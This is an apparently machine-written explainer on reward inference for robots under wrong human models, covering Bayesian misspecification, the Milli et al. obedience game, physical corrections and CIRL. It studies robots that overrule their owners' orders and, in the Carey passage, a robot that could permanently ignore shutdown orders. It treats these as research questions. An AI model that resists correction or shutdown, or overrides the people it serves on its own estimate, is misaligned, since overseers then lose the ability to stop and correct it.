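# Whether learning a person's true preferences is enough for safe robot behaviour when the model of the person is wrong

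## The question and the ideas it rests on

Reward inference gives a robot a goal by having it estimate what a person wants from what they do, such as giving demonstrations, corrections or orders. Engineers turned to it because written goals leave things out. For example, an instruction to fetch coffee quickly leaves out the need to avoid laptops and children. To infer what people want from their actions, the robot needs an assumption about how people act on their wants. This assumption is called the *human model*, and it is always partly wrong.

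Suppose the estimate of the owner's preferences is exactly right anyway. A robot carrying coffee across a living room has learned how its owner weighs speed against spills, and that the owner cares far more about the children than about either. The owner's daughter is standing by the table. The robot expects her to stay there, as people standing by tables usually do, and passes close behind her. She steps back and the coffee scalds her, because the robot predicted her movement wrongly even though it had learned the owner's preferences correctly.

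The question is whether a robot will act safely just because its estimate of a person's preferences converges to the true ones, and what else it needs if that isn't enough.

An accident like the coffee one happened in July 2022, when a chess-playing robot at the Moscow Chess Open gripped its seven-year-old opponent's finger and broke it, as the Associated Press reported in *Chess-playing robot breaks child's finger at Moscow event* (2022). The Washington Times (2022) described a video in which the arm removed a piece, the boy quickly moved another onto the same square, and the arm closed on his finger as it reached for that piece. The president of the city's chess federation said that players have to give the machine time after a move, according to Angelova and McCluskey (2022) in *Chess-playing robot breaks boy's finger at Moscow tournament*. These accounts don't suggest that the robot had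 inferred anyone's preferences, so the case doesn't test reward inference. Still, the trouble came from the machine's reliance on opponents waiting, which this boy didn't do, more than from its goal of playing chess.

### Rewards, policies and the human model

A *reward function* is a rule that scores states or actions, and the robot chooses its actions to make the total score high. Roboticists often build the rule from *features*, which are measurable aspects of a situation such as the tilt of a cup, and give each feature a weight, called a *reward parameter*. The symbol θ* stands for the person's true preferences and θ for the robot's estimate of them. A *policy* is a rule for picking an action in each situation, and an *optimal* policy for a reward function has the highest expected total score.

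Reinforcement learning derives a policy from a reward function. Inferring a reward function from demonstrations is usually called *inverse reinforcement learning* because it works in the opposite direction. A 2026 review, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, takes its statement of the problem from Ng and Russell, who in 2000 had two uses in mind. One was modelling how people and animals learn. The other, on which safety depends, was supplying a reward function for an artificial agent to act on.

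In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) describe a person teaching a robot to carry a coffee cup across a cluttered table with a laptop on it. The numbers that follow are invented. The short path is 1.5 metres long and passes close to the laptop, while the other swings wide and is 2 metres long. The owner's θ* subtracts 2 points per metre and another 3 points for passing close to the laptop. The short path scores −6 and the wide one −4, so the wide path is better by 2 points.

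Will the owner always demonstrate the wide path? Probably not, since people get tired and their hands slip. The usual human model allows for this by assuming that people are *noisily rational* (the literature also says "Boltzmann-rational"): they choose better options with higher probability, but not every time. In the form that Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use for many kinds of feedback, the probability that a person picks option c from a set C is, in the simplest case,

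$$P(c \mid \theta) = \frac{\exp(\beta \, R_\theta(c))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta \, R_\theta(c'))}$$

where R_θ(c) is the score of the option and β measures how reliable the person is. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows without limit the choice becomes perfect, as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains. With β = 1 the owner of the coffee cup takes the wide path 88% of the time, and with β = 3 more than 99% of the time. The robot runs the formula backwards by Bayes' rule. After each choice it multiplies the probability of every candidate θ by the probability of that choice under θ, then rescales so that everything sums to one.

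The exponential has a principled justification, because Jeon and colleagues derive it as the distribution that assumes the least (the maximum-entropy distribution) about a person who settles for an option that is good enough on average. It has also worked with mobile robots, autonomous cars and robot arms, according to *LESS is More* (2020). *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still describes it as the standard assumption when developers train language models on people's preferences between answers.

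The probability of any path depends heavily on which alternatives the robot counts, a weakness that *LESS is More* also points out. If the robot lists ten nearly identical short paths past the laptop instead of one, the predicted chance of the wide path with β = 1 falls from 88% to about 42%, though nothing about the owner has changed.

### What happens to learning when the human model is wrong

Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, calls a model *misspecified* if no setting of its parameters generates the data. In reward inference, the term must also cover errors in parts of the model that the robot holds fixed, such as the assumption that people mostly do what they prefer. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, list ways that assumption fails: people are short-sighted, they are too optimistic,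 and they steer a robot arm badly when they don't know its controls. Hong and colleagues expect that nobody will ever have a perfect model of human behaviour.

Suppose someone walks between two rooms every day, by a left or a right route, and a robot tries to learn which route they prefer. The robot's model assumes that a person who prefers left takes the left route on 80% of trips, and that a person who prefers right takes it on 20%. (In the formula, the preferred route is worth 1 point more than the other, and β = ln 4, about 1.39.) The real person prefers right but goes left on 14 of 20 trips out of habit.

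Each trip to the left is four times as probable under "prefers left" as under "prefers right", so it multiplies the odds on "prefers left" by four, and each trip to the right divides them by four. Starting from even odds, the robot ends at 4¹⁴ ÷ 4⁶ = 4⁸, or 65,536 to 1, in favour of the wrong preference. Another 20 trips like these would raise the odds above four billion to 1.

*Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) shows where such learning ends. With enough data, the probability concentrates on the set of parameter values whose predictions are closest to the real behaviour. This set depends on the model, the starting beliefs and how the data really arise. The measure of closeness is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over all possible actions, where p is an action's real probability and q is its predicted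 probability. The divergence is zero when the predicted probabilities match the real ones, and it grows as real actions become more surprising under the model. Each new observation shifts the log odds between two hypotheses, on average, by the difference between their divergences.

Here is the calculation for four people who all prefer the right route, with the odds after 20 trips in exactly the stated proportions.

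| Share of trips to the left | KL divergence from "prefers left" | KL divergence from "prefers right" | Robot's odds after 20 trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.028 | 0.583 | 65,536 to 1 for left (wrong) |
| 50% | 0.223 | 0.223 | even |
| 40% | 0.382 | 0.105 | 256 to 1 for right |
| 20% | 0.832 | 0 | 16,777,216 to 1 for right |

Only the person who goes left on 20% of trips fits the model. The person who goes left on 40% of trips and right on 60% fits neither setting, yet the robot infers this person's preference correctly and grows surer with every week of data. Convergence to θ* is therefore possible under a wrong model. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) shows the same thing in an experiment that learned a reward from preferences between pairs of options. The experiment used choice data distorted so that no reward function could reproduce them,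 but without changing which reward function was closest. With more data, the learned reward still approached that closest function, although the predicted choice probabilities remained inaccurate.

When the person splits trips evenly, both settings are equally close to the truth, and Berk showed that the probabilities then need not converge. The robot's log-odds follow a random walk. After 10,000 trips, one route will typically lead the other by about a hundred trips by chance, and the robot will be almost certain of a preference, though it may later reverse that conclusion.

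The robot may not notice that its model of the person is wrong, because a wrong model can still fit the person's behaviour. Suppose θ has a continuous scale instead of two settings, so that it can express a mild preference as well as a strong one. For the person with the habit, the estimate now settles on "left is better by 0.61 points", which predicts 70% of trips to the left. This matches the person's behaviour perfectly, but the estimated preference is the reverse of the true one. Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay from the late 2010s, attribute the difficulty to the fact that human values are never directly observed. If a learner is trained only to predict actions, nothing in the training favours the right explanation of them. For example, if someone walks to a café that has already closed, and the robot assumes that the person knew, it will conclude that the person likes walks.

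In a simulation, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task that matters to her, and she puts it off until the last day. After six days, a learner that assumes noisy rationality is very confident that she doesn't care about the task. When she finally does the work, this learner attributes the whole episode to noise and returns to roughly its initial estimate of how much she cares. A learner that allows for procrastination never becomes confident that she doesn't care.

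*Human irrationality* (2021) used random decision problems and a simulated driving task to compare the damage from a person's biases with the damage from ignoring them. It found that assuming the person was noisily rational did far more damage than the biases did when the robot knew about them. In one of its examples, a short-sighted person heads for a poor reward nearby because a better one lies too far ahead to see. A robot that assumes the person is noisily rational concludes that the nearby reward is nearly as good as the distant one.

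Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, generalised such cases. They suppose that the learner has unlimited data and finds a reward function that reproduces the observed policy under its own human model, then ask when that reward function is good enough. A summary on the Alignment Forum, which has the same title as the paper, says that for the noisily rational model and people who take every action now and then, the learned reward is sure to have the right optimal policies exactly when the best actions are always the most likely ones. If right is the best action, someone who goes right 60% of the time meets this condition, but someone who usually goes left does not. A wrong β does less harm, because the learned reward still ranks all policies correctly. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that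 a person with a different β behaves just like one with the assumed β and a rescaled reward. But the model does not tolerate wrong assumptions about how steeply people discount the future, which is close to the short-sighted person's problem, or about what their actions lead to.

More data won't generally help, as Jewson notes, and the robot's stated uncertainty doesn't indicate its real error. A common fix is to raise the probability of each observation to a power below one, so that every observation counts for less. With a power of one half, the robot in the route example would reach odds of 256 to 1 after 20 trips instead of 65,536 to 1. It would still be wrong, and it would still approach certainty with more trips.

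### If the estimate is right

If the learning succeeds and θ reaches θ*, one can argue that nothing more is needed. By definition, no policy achieves more of the true reward than the optimal one. If the person minds injuries, injuries lower the reward, so the optimal policy already avoids them as far as the person would want. An added safeguard either changes nothing or replaces the robot's action with one that is no better by the person's own standards. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) proved a formal version of this argument for a robot that takes orders, in *Should Robots be Obedient?*

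The argument is valid, but it assumes a lot. The robot estimates a person's preferences from their behaviour, chooses a policy based on that estimate, and then carries out the policy among real people, which produces the outcome. Convergence to θ* shows only that the first of these three steps succeeds.

To turn its estimate into a policy, the robot has to compute good actions, which it will do only approximately in any rich environment. It will also sometimes have to act on an estimate that is close to θ* but not equal to it. Hong and colleagues point out that some environments amplify small differences between the learned reward and the true one, so a close estimate alone guarantees little about how the robot will behave.

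The outcome then depends on what people do while the robot acts. To predict that, the robot again needs a human model, which may well be the same one it used for inference. The person who goes right on 60% of trips goes left on the other 40%, but the robot predicts 20%, even though it has the person's preference right. If it sends a heavy cart down the left route whenever the person sets out, the cart will meet them twice as often as the robot expects. More data only makes the robot more confident in the setting that produces the bad prediction. This is why some engineers add a *safety filter*, a separate component that overrides an action that could lead to a forbidden state.

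The links can also form a loop, since a robot's actions affect what it observes. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) gives the example of an agent with two possible actions and a model too simple to tell their effects apart. The closest parameter value is an average weighted by how often the agent takes each action, so a change in the policy also changes the value the agent ends up learning.

### What "safe" has to mean

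People disagree about whether learning a person's true preferences is enough for safe behaviour partly because "safe" covers at least three tests, and a robot can pass some while failing others.

One test of safe behaviour is low *regret* under θ*. Regret is how much less true reward a policy earns than the best possible policy. For example, a robot that takes the short path past the laptop has a regret of 2 points. The argument that learning θ* is enough for safety addresses this test.

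Safety can also mean that the robot does no severe harm, before or after convergence. Regret is an expected total, so it can be low even when there is a small chance of disaster. Average regret per trip may also shrink towards zero over the years even if the robot injured someone in its first week. Milli and colleagues note that their theorem concerns the long run, and that a robot's early behaviour must not be dangerous either. The person harmed may also be someone other than the user. *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) describes a robot in Xinjiang whose spin kick hit a child in the audience. The child escaped serious injury, and engineers said the robot was working as intended.

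The remaining test is whether a person can still stop the robot. Suppose the earlier robot, which is sure at 65,536 to 1 that its user prefers the left route, treats orders as more evidence of the same kind. When the user tells it to go right, the odds drop only to 16,384 to 1, and the robot still goes left. It would take eight such orders in a row to bring the odds back to even.

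## A robot that may overrule orders

A self-driving car that is going too fast in the snow should let its owner take the wheel, but it shouldn't let a child switch it to manual driving by accident. Milli and colleagues used these two cases in 2017 to motivate a formal game in which a robot can disobey orders. In that game, learning the person's true preferences, θ*, is enough for the robot to act as well as possible in the long run, under conditions set out in the proof.

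### The supervision game

A person supervises a robot over many rounds. In each round the person orders one action, and the robot takes either that action or a different one. The person and the robot share a reward function. Each action a has features φ(a), which the robot can see, and its reward is the weighted sum θ* · φ(a). Only the person knows the weights θ*, so the robot has to learn about them from the orders, some of which may be mistakes.

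A blindly obedient robot always does what the person ordered. The alternative is a robot that estimates θ from all the orders so far and takes the action that scores highest under its estimate.

*Obedience* is the probability that the robot does as ordered. The *autonomy advantage*, written Δ, is the extra reward the robot can expect compared with simply following the order:

$$\Delta_n = \mathbb{E}\left[R(a_n) - R(o_n)\right]$$

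Here o_n is the order in round n and a_n is what the robot does. A blindly obedient robot has an advantage of zero, so a robot can gain an advantage only by sometimes disobeying.

With β = 1, the owner of the coffee cup orders the wide path on 88% of trips and the short path past the laptop on the rest. A robot that knows θ* always takes the wide path, so its obedience is 0.88. On the other 12% of trips it scores 2 points more than it would by obeying, an advantage of about 0.24 points per trip overall. With a more reliable owner (β = 3), the advantage shrinks to less than 0.01, and with an owner who never made mistakes it would be zero. Milli and colleagues prove that the best possible robot is blindly obedient exactly when the person always gives the best order.

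### Why convergence is enough in this game

Their Theorem 2 covers any robot that acts on an estimate θ_n, where the probability that θ_n equals θ* approaches one as the rounds go on. The robot's autonomy advantage then approaches its maximum, the average gap between the best action and the person's order. Its obedience approaches the probability that the order is optimal, because in the long run it follows optimal orders and overrules the rest.

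The proof splits each round into two cases, one where the estimate is right and one where it is wrong. Write a*_n for the best action in round n and Δ̄_n for the largest possible advantage. The reward of the order cancels, which leaves

$$\Delta_n - \bar{\Delta}_n = \mathbb{E}[R(a_n) - R(a^*_n) \mid \theta_n = \theta^*]\,P(\theta_n = \theta^*) + \mathbb{E}[R(a_n) - R(a^*_n) \mid \theta_n \neq \theta^*]\,P(\theta_n \neq \theta^*)$$

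The first term is zero because the robot picks a best action when the estimate is right. The second term goes to zero because the robot can lose only a limited amount of reward when the estimate is wrong, and the probability of a wrong estimate goes to zero. The same argument works for obedience, provided that the robot takes the ordered action whenever several actions tie for best.

This proof doesn't use the human model. The model affects whether θ_n reaches θ*, but after that the robot only compares θ* · φ(a) across the available actions. In the earlier example, the person prefers the right route but takes it on only 60% of trips, while the robot predicts 80%. That false prediction does no harm in the supervision game, because the robot has the preference right and only has to choose a route.

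This works because the robot in this game sees all the relevant features before it acts, and nothing the person does afterwards changes the score. The game has no equivalent of the daughter stepping back into the hot coffee. If the outcome depended on the person's next move, as it does when two people cook together, the robot would again need its model of the person to choose an action.

The rounds are also independent, so a laptop soaked in one round is dry in the next, and no action changes what the robot will face or learn later. In a longer task, the robot might not reach θ* until its own mistakes had done irreversible damage. The proof also requires exact optimisation, meaning that the robot always finds the action that scores highest under its estimate. This is easy with ten actions but much harder for an arm that can move along infinitely many paths. Finally, rewards must be bounded,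 since otherwise errors could become more harmful as they became rarer, and the second term might never vanish.

The condition is strict because it requires the estimate to equal θ* exactly. A robot choosing between "prefers left" and "prefers right" can meet it, but if the weights can take any value, the estimate will typically come close to θ* without ever equalling it. A close estimate still limits how much reward the robot loses. In a single round, the loss is at most the size of the error in θ times the size of the difference between the features of the action it took and those of the best one. In the coffee example, the true penalty for passing the laptop is 3 points, and the robot switches to the short path only if it estimates the penalty at less than 1. If it has the points lost per metre right, it loses no reward when its error in the penalty is smaller than 2 points.

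Theorem 2 gives no rate of convergence, so it doesn't tell us how the robot performs in early rounds. Theorem 1 covers every round for a robot that has the right models and acts on the *posterior mean*, the average of all candidate values of θ weighted by their current probabilities. Such a robot's autonomy advantage is never negative on average over all the people it might be working for, but it can be negative for a particular person. Suppose nine people in ten prefer the right route by 1 point, the rest prefer the left by 1 point, and β = ln 4 as before. The robot starts at odds of 9 to 1 in favour of right. If its owner prefers left and orders it to go left, the odds only fall to 9 to 4, and the robot still goes right. This policy is best for the population as a whole, but this owner has to give the order twice before the robot obeys.

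*The Oversight Game* (2025) models an agent that can either act on its own or ask a person first. It proves that if the agent gradually replaces asking with acting, and each change improves its own value, the person's value never falls during learning. But the theorem assumes that the game ties the agent's gains to the person's, whereas in reward inference the robot has to learn what counts as a gain for the person.

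### A wrong guess about how reliable the person is

The simplest error in the human model is a wrong β. Milli and colleagues show in Theorem 5 that this error does not change the choices of a *maximum-likelihood* robot, which picks the θ that makes the observed orders most probable and ignores any prior beliefs. The formula for noisy rationality contains β and θ only as a product, so a robot that assumes half the real β infers 2θ* instead of θ*. It still makes the same choices, because doubling a reward does not change which action is best.

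The robot that acts on the posterior mean doesn't have this protection. Suppose the minority owner has now ordered "left" twice. With β = ln 4, each order multiplies the odds on left by four, so they reach 16 to 9 and the robot goes left. If the robot wrongly assumes β = ln 2, each order only doubles the odds, so they reach 4 to 9 and the robot still goes right. A maximum-likelihood robot would have gone left after the first order under either assumption. Milli and colleagues see this as a reason to prefer such a robot even when the Bayesian calculation is computationally feasible.

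β and θ appear only as a product, so feedback alone can't reveal β. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that estimating β requires a calibration reward, meaning a task where the robot already knows what the person is trying to achieve.

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested such a calibration with robots that acted on the posterior mean. In simulated grid worlds, the robot first collected five pieces of feedback on each of four known reward functions and fitted β to them. It then inferred an unknown reward from five more pieces of feedback. When the simulated people were very unreliable, the fitted β led to much lower regret than the default β = 1 and did about as well as the true value. Overestimating people's reliability did far more damage than underestimating it, because a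 robot with a high β treats every slip as strong evidence. Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend erring towards a lower β.

When a robot takes orders, assuming a cautious, lower β reduces the risk that it learns from the person's mistakes, but also makes it harder to redirect when its prior is wrong. The minority owner needs two orders to get the robot to go left if it assumes β = ln 4, but four if it assumes β = ln 2.

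Theorem 5 also covers only people whose mistakes are random in the way the formula describes. If someone prefers right but goes left on 70% of trips out of habit, a maximum-likelihood robot will conclude that they prefer left, whatever positive β it assumes.

Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that, in tasks that unfold over time, even the slightest error about how steeply the person discounts the future, or about what their actions lead to, can leave the robot with a reward almost unrelated to the true one. This is a worst case, and they note that ruling out some reward functions in advance might avoid it. The repeated supervision game avoids it because no round affects later ones.

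### Missing and surplus features

A robot can also be wrong about what people might care about, which Milli and colleagues studied in a simulation. At the start of each run, the computer drew ten reward weights from a standard normal distribution. Each round, it drew ten new actions, each with ten features from the same distribution, and a noisily rational simulated person (β = 0.5) ordered one of them. On average, the best of the ten actions is worth about 4.7 points and a randomly picked one is worth zero.

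When a maximum-likelihood robot had the right features, its advantage rose over 100 rounds towards a ceiling, which is below 1.6 points per round in the paper's plot. As the robot learned, its obedience fell towards the share of orders that were optimal. In runs with β between 1 and 0.1, less reliable people eventually gained more from an autonomous robot, but the robot took longer to reach that advantage because their orders carried less information.

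Milli and colleagues then gave the robot anywhere from 1 to 20 features, while the person still cared about 10. A robot with surplus features gradually learned to give them no weight, and its advantage still approached the maximum. It was also more obedient than a robot with exactly the right features, because the extra features gave it more ways to make sense of an order. A robot with missing features was less obedient than it should have been, and its advantage could turn negative, meaning the person would have been better off with a robot that simply obeyed.

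Missing one of the simulation's ten features hardly affects the robot's score, but missing seven makes it do worse than if it always obeyed. The features are independent of one another, so the ones the robot can't see act like extra noise in the orders, and it still learns the right relative weights for the rest. With unlimited data, a robot with nine features would earn about 4.5 points per round, one with three about 2.5, and one with a single feature about 1.2. Always following the person's orders earns a little over 3.

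Real features are rarely so independent or so equal in importance. Suppose the coffee robot has a term for path length but none for laptops. It sees its owner order the longer path on 88% of trips, and its best explanation is that the owner likes long paths, at 4 points per metre. The robot then takes the right path at this table, but it will also take the longest detour available when the table is empty.

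Because missing features did much more harm than surplus ones, Milli and colleagues recommend erring on the side of too many. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a risk of adding features. A robot may already have the right feature but have learned it in a way that doesn't carry over to a new room. If it adds another feature every time something doesn't fit, it can pick up accidental correlations. The paper proposes first checking whether the feature is missing or poorly learned. If the feature already exists, the robot trains it on more varied data instead of adding a new one.

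### A trial period of obedience

As a safeguard, Milli and colleagues propose a trial period in which the robot obeys every order while testing its own model. After each order, it checks whether it would have obeyed if that order had been its first.

The test relies on the fact that a maximum-likelihood robot follows a first order whenever some setting of the weights θ would make the ordered action the best one. (The designers have to cap the size of the weights, because with only one order the fit keeps improving as the weights grow.) If no θ makes the action best, no robot that acts on an estimate of θ will follow the order. Such orders should be rare if the model is right, so the robot checks whether a suitable θ exists for each order. If the share of orders that pass is clearly below one, the robot concludes that its model probably lacks something and obeys from then on. Otherwise it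 starts acting on its own estimate.

Suppose the table has three paths, 1.5, 1.75 and 2 metres long. A robot whose only feature is length can explain an order for the shortest or the longest path, but no weight on length makes the middle one the best. If the owner keeps ordering the middle path because it just clears the laptop, those orders will reveal that the robot's model is missing a feature.

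In the simulation, the trial lasted ten orders. Robots with missing features did better with the trial than without it, and robots with no missing features did just as well either way.

The trial can still miss a lot. With only the two original paths, a robot with no feature for laptops can explain either order, so it passes every time and continues to infer that its owner likes detours. The trial also gives no warning about the person who goes left out of habit. It gets weaker as the robot has more features, so the advice to include plenty of them works against it. With ten actions and nine or more features, there is practically always some θ that makes any given action the best, so the robot can't fail. The trial could never have caught a single missing feature in this simulation. That does little harm when all features matter about equally, but it could be disastrous if the missing one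 is whether a child is in the way.

Ten orders are also a small sample. If a gap in the model shows up in 5% of orders, there is a 60% chance that it won't show up during the trial. Obeying during the trial is also risky, because with β = 1 the coffee owner has a 72% chance of sending the cup past the laptop at least once in ten orders.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, raises an objection that a longer trial wouldn't answer. (In CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a person and a robot share a reward that only the person knows.) Suppose a programming error makes the robot treat two different actions as one, such as putting a cup down and dropping it, to adapt Carey's abstract example. The person always orders the robot to put the cup down. The robot records each order as one for the merged action, predicts these orders perfectly and passes the trial.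 It then starts choosing the merged action for itself, and always carries it out by dropping the cup. If the better of the two actions were shutting down, the robot could ignore shutdown orders permanently.

The test compares orders with predictions, and both use the robot's own list of actions, so the test cannot detect an error in that list. Such errors can also corrupt what the robot learns. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examines robots that are wrong about which options a person had, and finds that the damage depends heavily on the kind of mistake. In the most extreme case, the option the robot believes the person chose is the worst one for their true reward, so the robot updates strongly towards the opposite of what they want.

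Later work replaced the one-off trial with continuous checks. In *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (2021), a person steers a robot arm while the robot adjusts their input to help. The robot repeatedly estimates how well each goal it knows explains the person's actions. When none fits well, it helps less, and it can ask the person to demonstrate the new goal. This would catch a gap in the robot's model that first appears long after a one-off trial had ended.

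Merker and colleagues look for features on the robot's list that the demonstrations haven't covered well enough. If a person cares about a feature and demonstrates it properly, its value should vary little from one demonstration to the next. When a feature varies widely, the robot tells the person in plain language that it is unsure about that feature and asks for demonstrations that address it. In a simulation and in a user study with a real robot arm, the robot recovered the reward better with this method than by asking random questions. The method can't help with a feature missing from the robot's list, because the robot has no values of that feature to compare.

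### Refusing because of danger

In the supervision game, the robot disobeys because it has inferred the person's preferences more accurately than a single order can convey them. A guide dog, by contrast, refuses to step into the road because it can see a car its handler can't.

Hornig and Mirsky (2026) model this second case in *The Intelligent Disobedience Game*. The person can recognise actions that lead straight to the goal, but only the assistant can tell harmful actions from harmless ones. The assistant gains a point for blocking a harmful order and loses one for blocking a harmless order or carrying out a harmful one. Its best policy is to refuse harmful orders and obey all others, and it needs no estimate of θ* to do so. If a safe route to the goal exists, the person reaches it under optimal play. If none exists, the two can end up in a "safety trap", where the assistant prevents harm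 indefinitely but the person never reaches the goal.

The guarantee depends on the assistant recognising every hazard in a world that doesn't change. Hornig and Mirsky acknowledge that real systems make mistakes and could carry out a harmful order. In their game, the assistant has to know what is dangerous instead of what the person wants. Danger may be easier to check, but the assistant can also misjudge it.

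Neither game lets the person argue with a refusal. In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) argue that a machine that refuses an order must give its reasons, and that users should be able to override the refusal if they accept a danger to themselves, but not if the order would endanger people nearby. Under such a rule, the owner whose robot keeps going right could find out that it is relying on what most people prefer, and overrule it at once.

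## A robot arm corrected by hand

Someone who sees a robot arm carrying a cup too high above a table can push the arm down. The arm gives way, but if it doesn't learn from the push, it returns to its planned path as soon as the person lets go. Roboticists therefore treat a push as evidence about θ*, much as an order was in the supervision game. A push is harder to interpret than an order because it corrects the path at only one moment and usually changes several things at once.

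### From one push to a new path

When the person pushes, the robot bends its whole planned path smoothly in the direction of the push, and treats the bent path as one the person would like better. Write Φ for the features of a path, each added up over all its moments. The robot then updates its estimate by

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \alpha\,(\Phi_{\text{pushed}} - \Phi_{\text{planned}})$$

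where α is the step size. It plans a new path with the new θ and follows that until the next push.

Suppose the only feature is height above the table, and its weight starts at zero. The heights along the planned path add up to 5 metres, and a downward push bends the path so that the total falls to 3 metres. With α = 0.1, the weight becomes 0.1 × (3 − 5) = −0.2. The robot now loses 0.2 points for every metre of total height, so it plans a lower path.

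The rule comes from the noisily rational model. An approximation that compares the pushed path only with the planned one gives θ · (Φ_pushed − Φ_planned) as the log-probability of the push under θ. The robot also assumes that θ is probably near its current estimate, so it subtracts the squared distance between the two, divided by 2α. The update above gives the θ that maximizes the total.

### A push that teaches the wrong thing

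*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes what this rule does when a feature is missing. A woman wants the arm to stay farther from her body, so she pushes it away. The robot has a feature for distance from the table but none for distance from people. Her push also happens to lower the arm, so the robot learns to keep the arm close to the table.

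With the numbers above, suppose her push reduces the total height from 5 metres to 4.5. The weight on height becomes −0.05, and the new path is slightly lower but just as close to her, so she pushes again. If every push lowers the arm by the same amount, the weight reaches −1 after twenty pushes. Her corrections are consistent, but the estimate keeps moving in a direction she never intended, and no value of θ available to the robot would keep the arm away from her. Tracking uncertainty about θ doesn't help, because Bayes' rule only distributes probability among the values the robot considers, even if all of them are wrong.

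The remedy that Bobu and colleagues propose relies on people not wasting effort. Someone who wants the arm lower will push it down. If they push mostly sideways and the arm sinks a little, they probably wanted something else. For each push u, the robot works out the smallest push u* that would have changed the known features by the same amount, and estimates

$$\hat{\beta} = \frac{k}{2\lambda\,(\lVert u \rVert^2 - \lVert u^* \rVert^2)}$$

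where k is the number of independent directions in which the person can push and λ is how much they mind the effort. Take k = 2 and λ = 1, and suppose only the downward part of a push changes the arm's height. A push of 3 units sideways and 1 unit down has a squared size of 10, while 1 unit straight down would have lowered the arm just as much. The estimate is 2 ÷ (2 × 9), or about 0.11. If the person pushes 1 unit down and slips sideways by only 0.1, it is 100.

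The researchers had 12 people push a seven-jointed arm as it carried a cup, to find out which values of β count as low. Each person deliberately changed the arm's height above the table, its distance from them or the angle of the cup. The researchers could later remove that feature from the robot's list, so that the push concerned something the robot didn't know about. The estimated β was significantly higher for pushes about known features. Pushes about missing features still changed the known ones noticeably, so a robot that learned from every push would have learned things people didn't mean to teach it.

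The robot can use these data to calculate the probability that a known feature explains a new push, and it multiplies the update by roughly this probability. θ therefore barely changes when no known feature explains the push. The trial period in the supervision game led to a single decision about the whole model, whereas here the robot decides how much to learn from each push.

Bobu and colleagues then tested the method with 12 people and four tasks. In two tasks the arm carried the cup too high, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. The robot's model included the relevant feature in one task of each pair. The researchers showed everyone the path to teach, so that there was a known θ* to compare with, and measured regret as the difference in features between that path and the actual one. When the model lacked the feature, regret was significantly lower with the new method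 than with the plain update (p = 0.001). When the model included it, the two methods did equally well.

The participants noticed less unintended learning, but they didn't rate the robot as better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. The method keeps a misleading push from changing the estimate, but it doesn't supply the missing feature. In the woman's case, the arm no longer stays near the table, but it still passes too close to her.

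### When a wrong explanation fits

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extends this work to full demonstrations, in which a person guides the arm through the whole task. The robot considers 19 weightings (θ) of three features (efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop), each combined with nine values of β from 0.01 to 100. Only the product of β and θ affects the predictions, so the researchers gave every θ the same length. β then measures how well a given weighting explains what the person did, whatever the reason for a poor fit.

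Twelve people guided a cup from a shelf to a table. When they avoided the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave a high β for the right weighting. When they kept the cup away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for, β was low for every weighting. The researchers then repeated this second task with the person in a different position. Some of the paths that avoided the person also happened to avoid the laptop, and from these the robot inferred with high confidence that the laptop was what mattered.

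As in the trial period, more features make a missing one harder to detect. Bobu and colleagues call this a fundamental problem, which only a lot of varied data can reduce. The paths that avoided the person but ignored the laptop did lower the robot's confidence when it considered all 12 demonstrations together.

The method also can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong human model. When asked to keep the cup close to the table, most people lowered it gradually, but the robot's reward function favoured lowering it to the table at once and keeping it there. The robot had the right feature, yet single demonstrations still looked like poor attempts. When it used all 12 demonstrations together, it identified the right weighting.

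Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot sharing a task with someone could respond to a push it can't explain by stopping to ask for clarification, while an assistive robot might ignore the push and continue as planned. Ignoring it is reasonable if the person bumped the arm by accident. But a push can also mean "get away from me", and if the robot ignores that, the person can't stop it by pushing. A low β is a good reason not to change θ, but it doesn't show that the planned path is safe to resume.

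### Pushing too hard

The plain update can fail even when the robot has every feature it needs. *StROL* (Mehta, Meng and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a person pushes a robot arm away from a pitcher but overcorrects, and the robot's estimate of what the person wants swings between avoiding the pitcher and approaching it.

Mehta and colleagues treat learning as a *dynamical system*, meaning something whose state changes from step to step by a fixed kind of rule, like a swinging pendulum. The state here is the estimate θ, and the resting point, or *equilibrium*, should be θ*. Write e for the error θ* − θ, and g for the update before it is multiplied by the step size. A push helps if it leaves a smaller error than before:

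$$\lVert e - \alpha g \rVert^2 < \lVert e \rVert^2, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad \alpha^2 \lVert g \rVert^2 - 2\alpha\,(e \cdot g) < 0$$

With a single parameter, an error of 1 and a step size of 0.5, an update of 1 moves the estimate by 0.5 and leaves an error of 0.5. An update of 5 moves it by 2.5, which overshoots θ* and leaves an error of 1.5. Any update between 0 and 4 reduces the error, so the push has to be in the right direction and not too strong.

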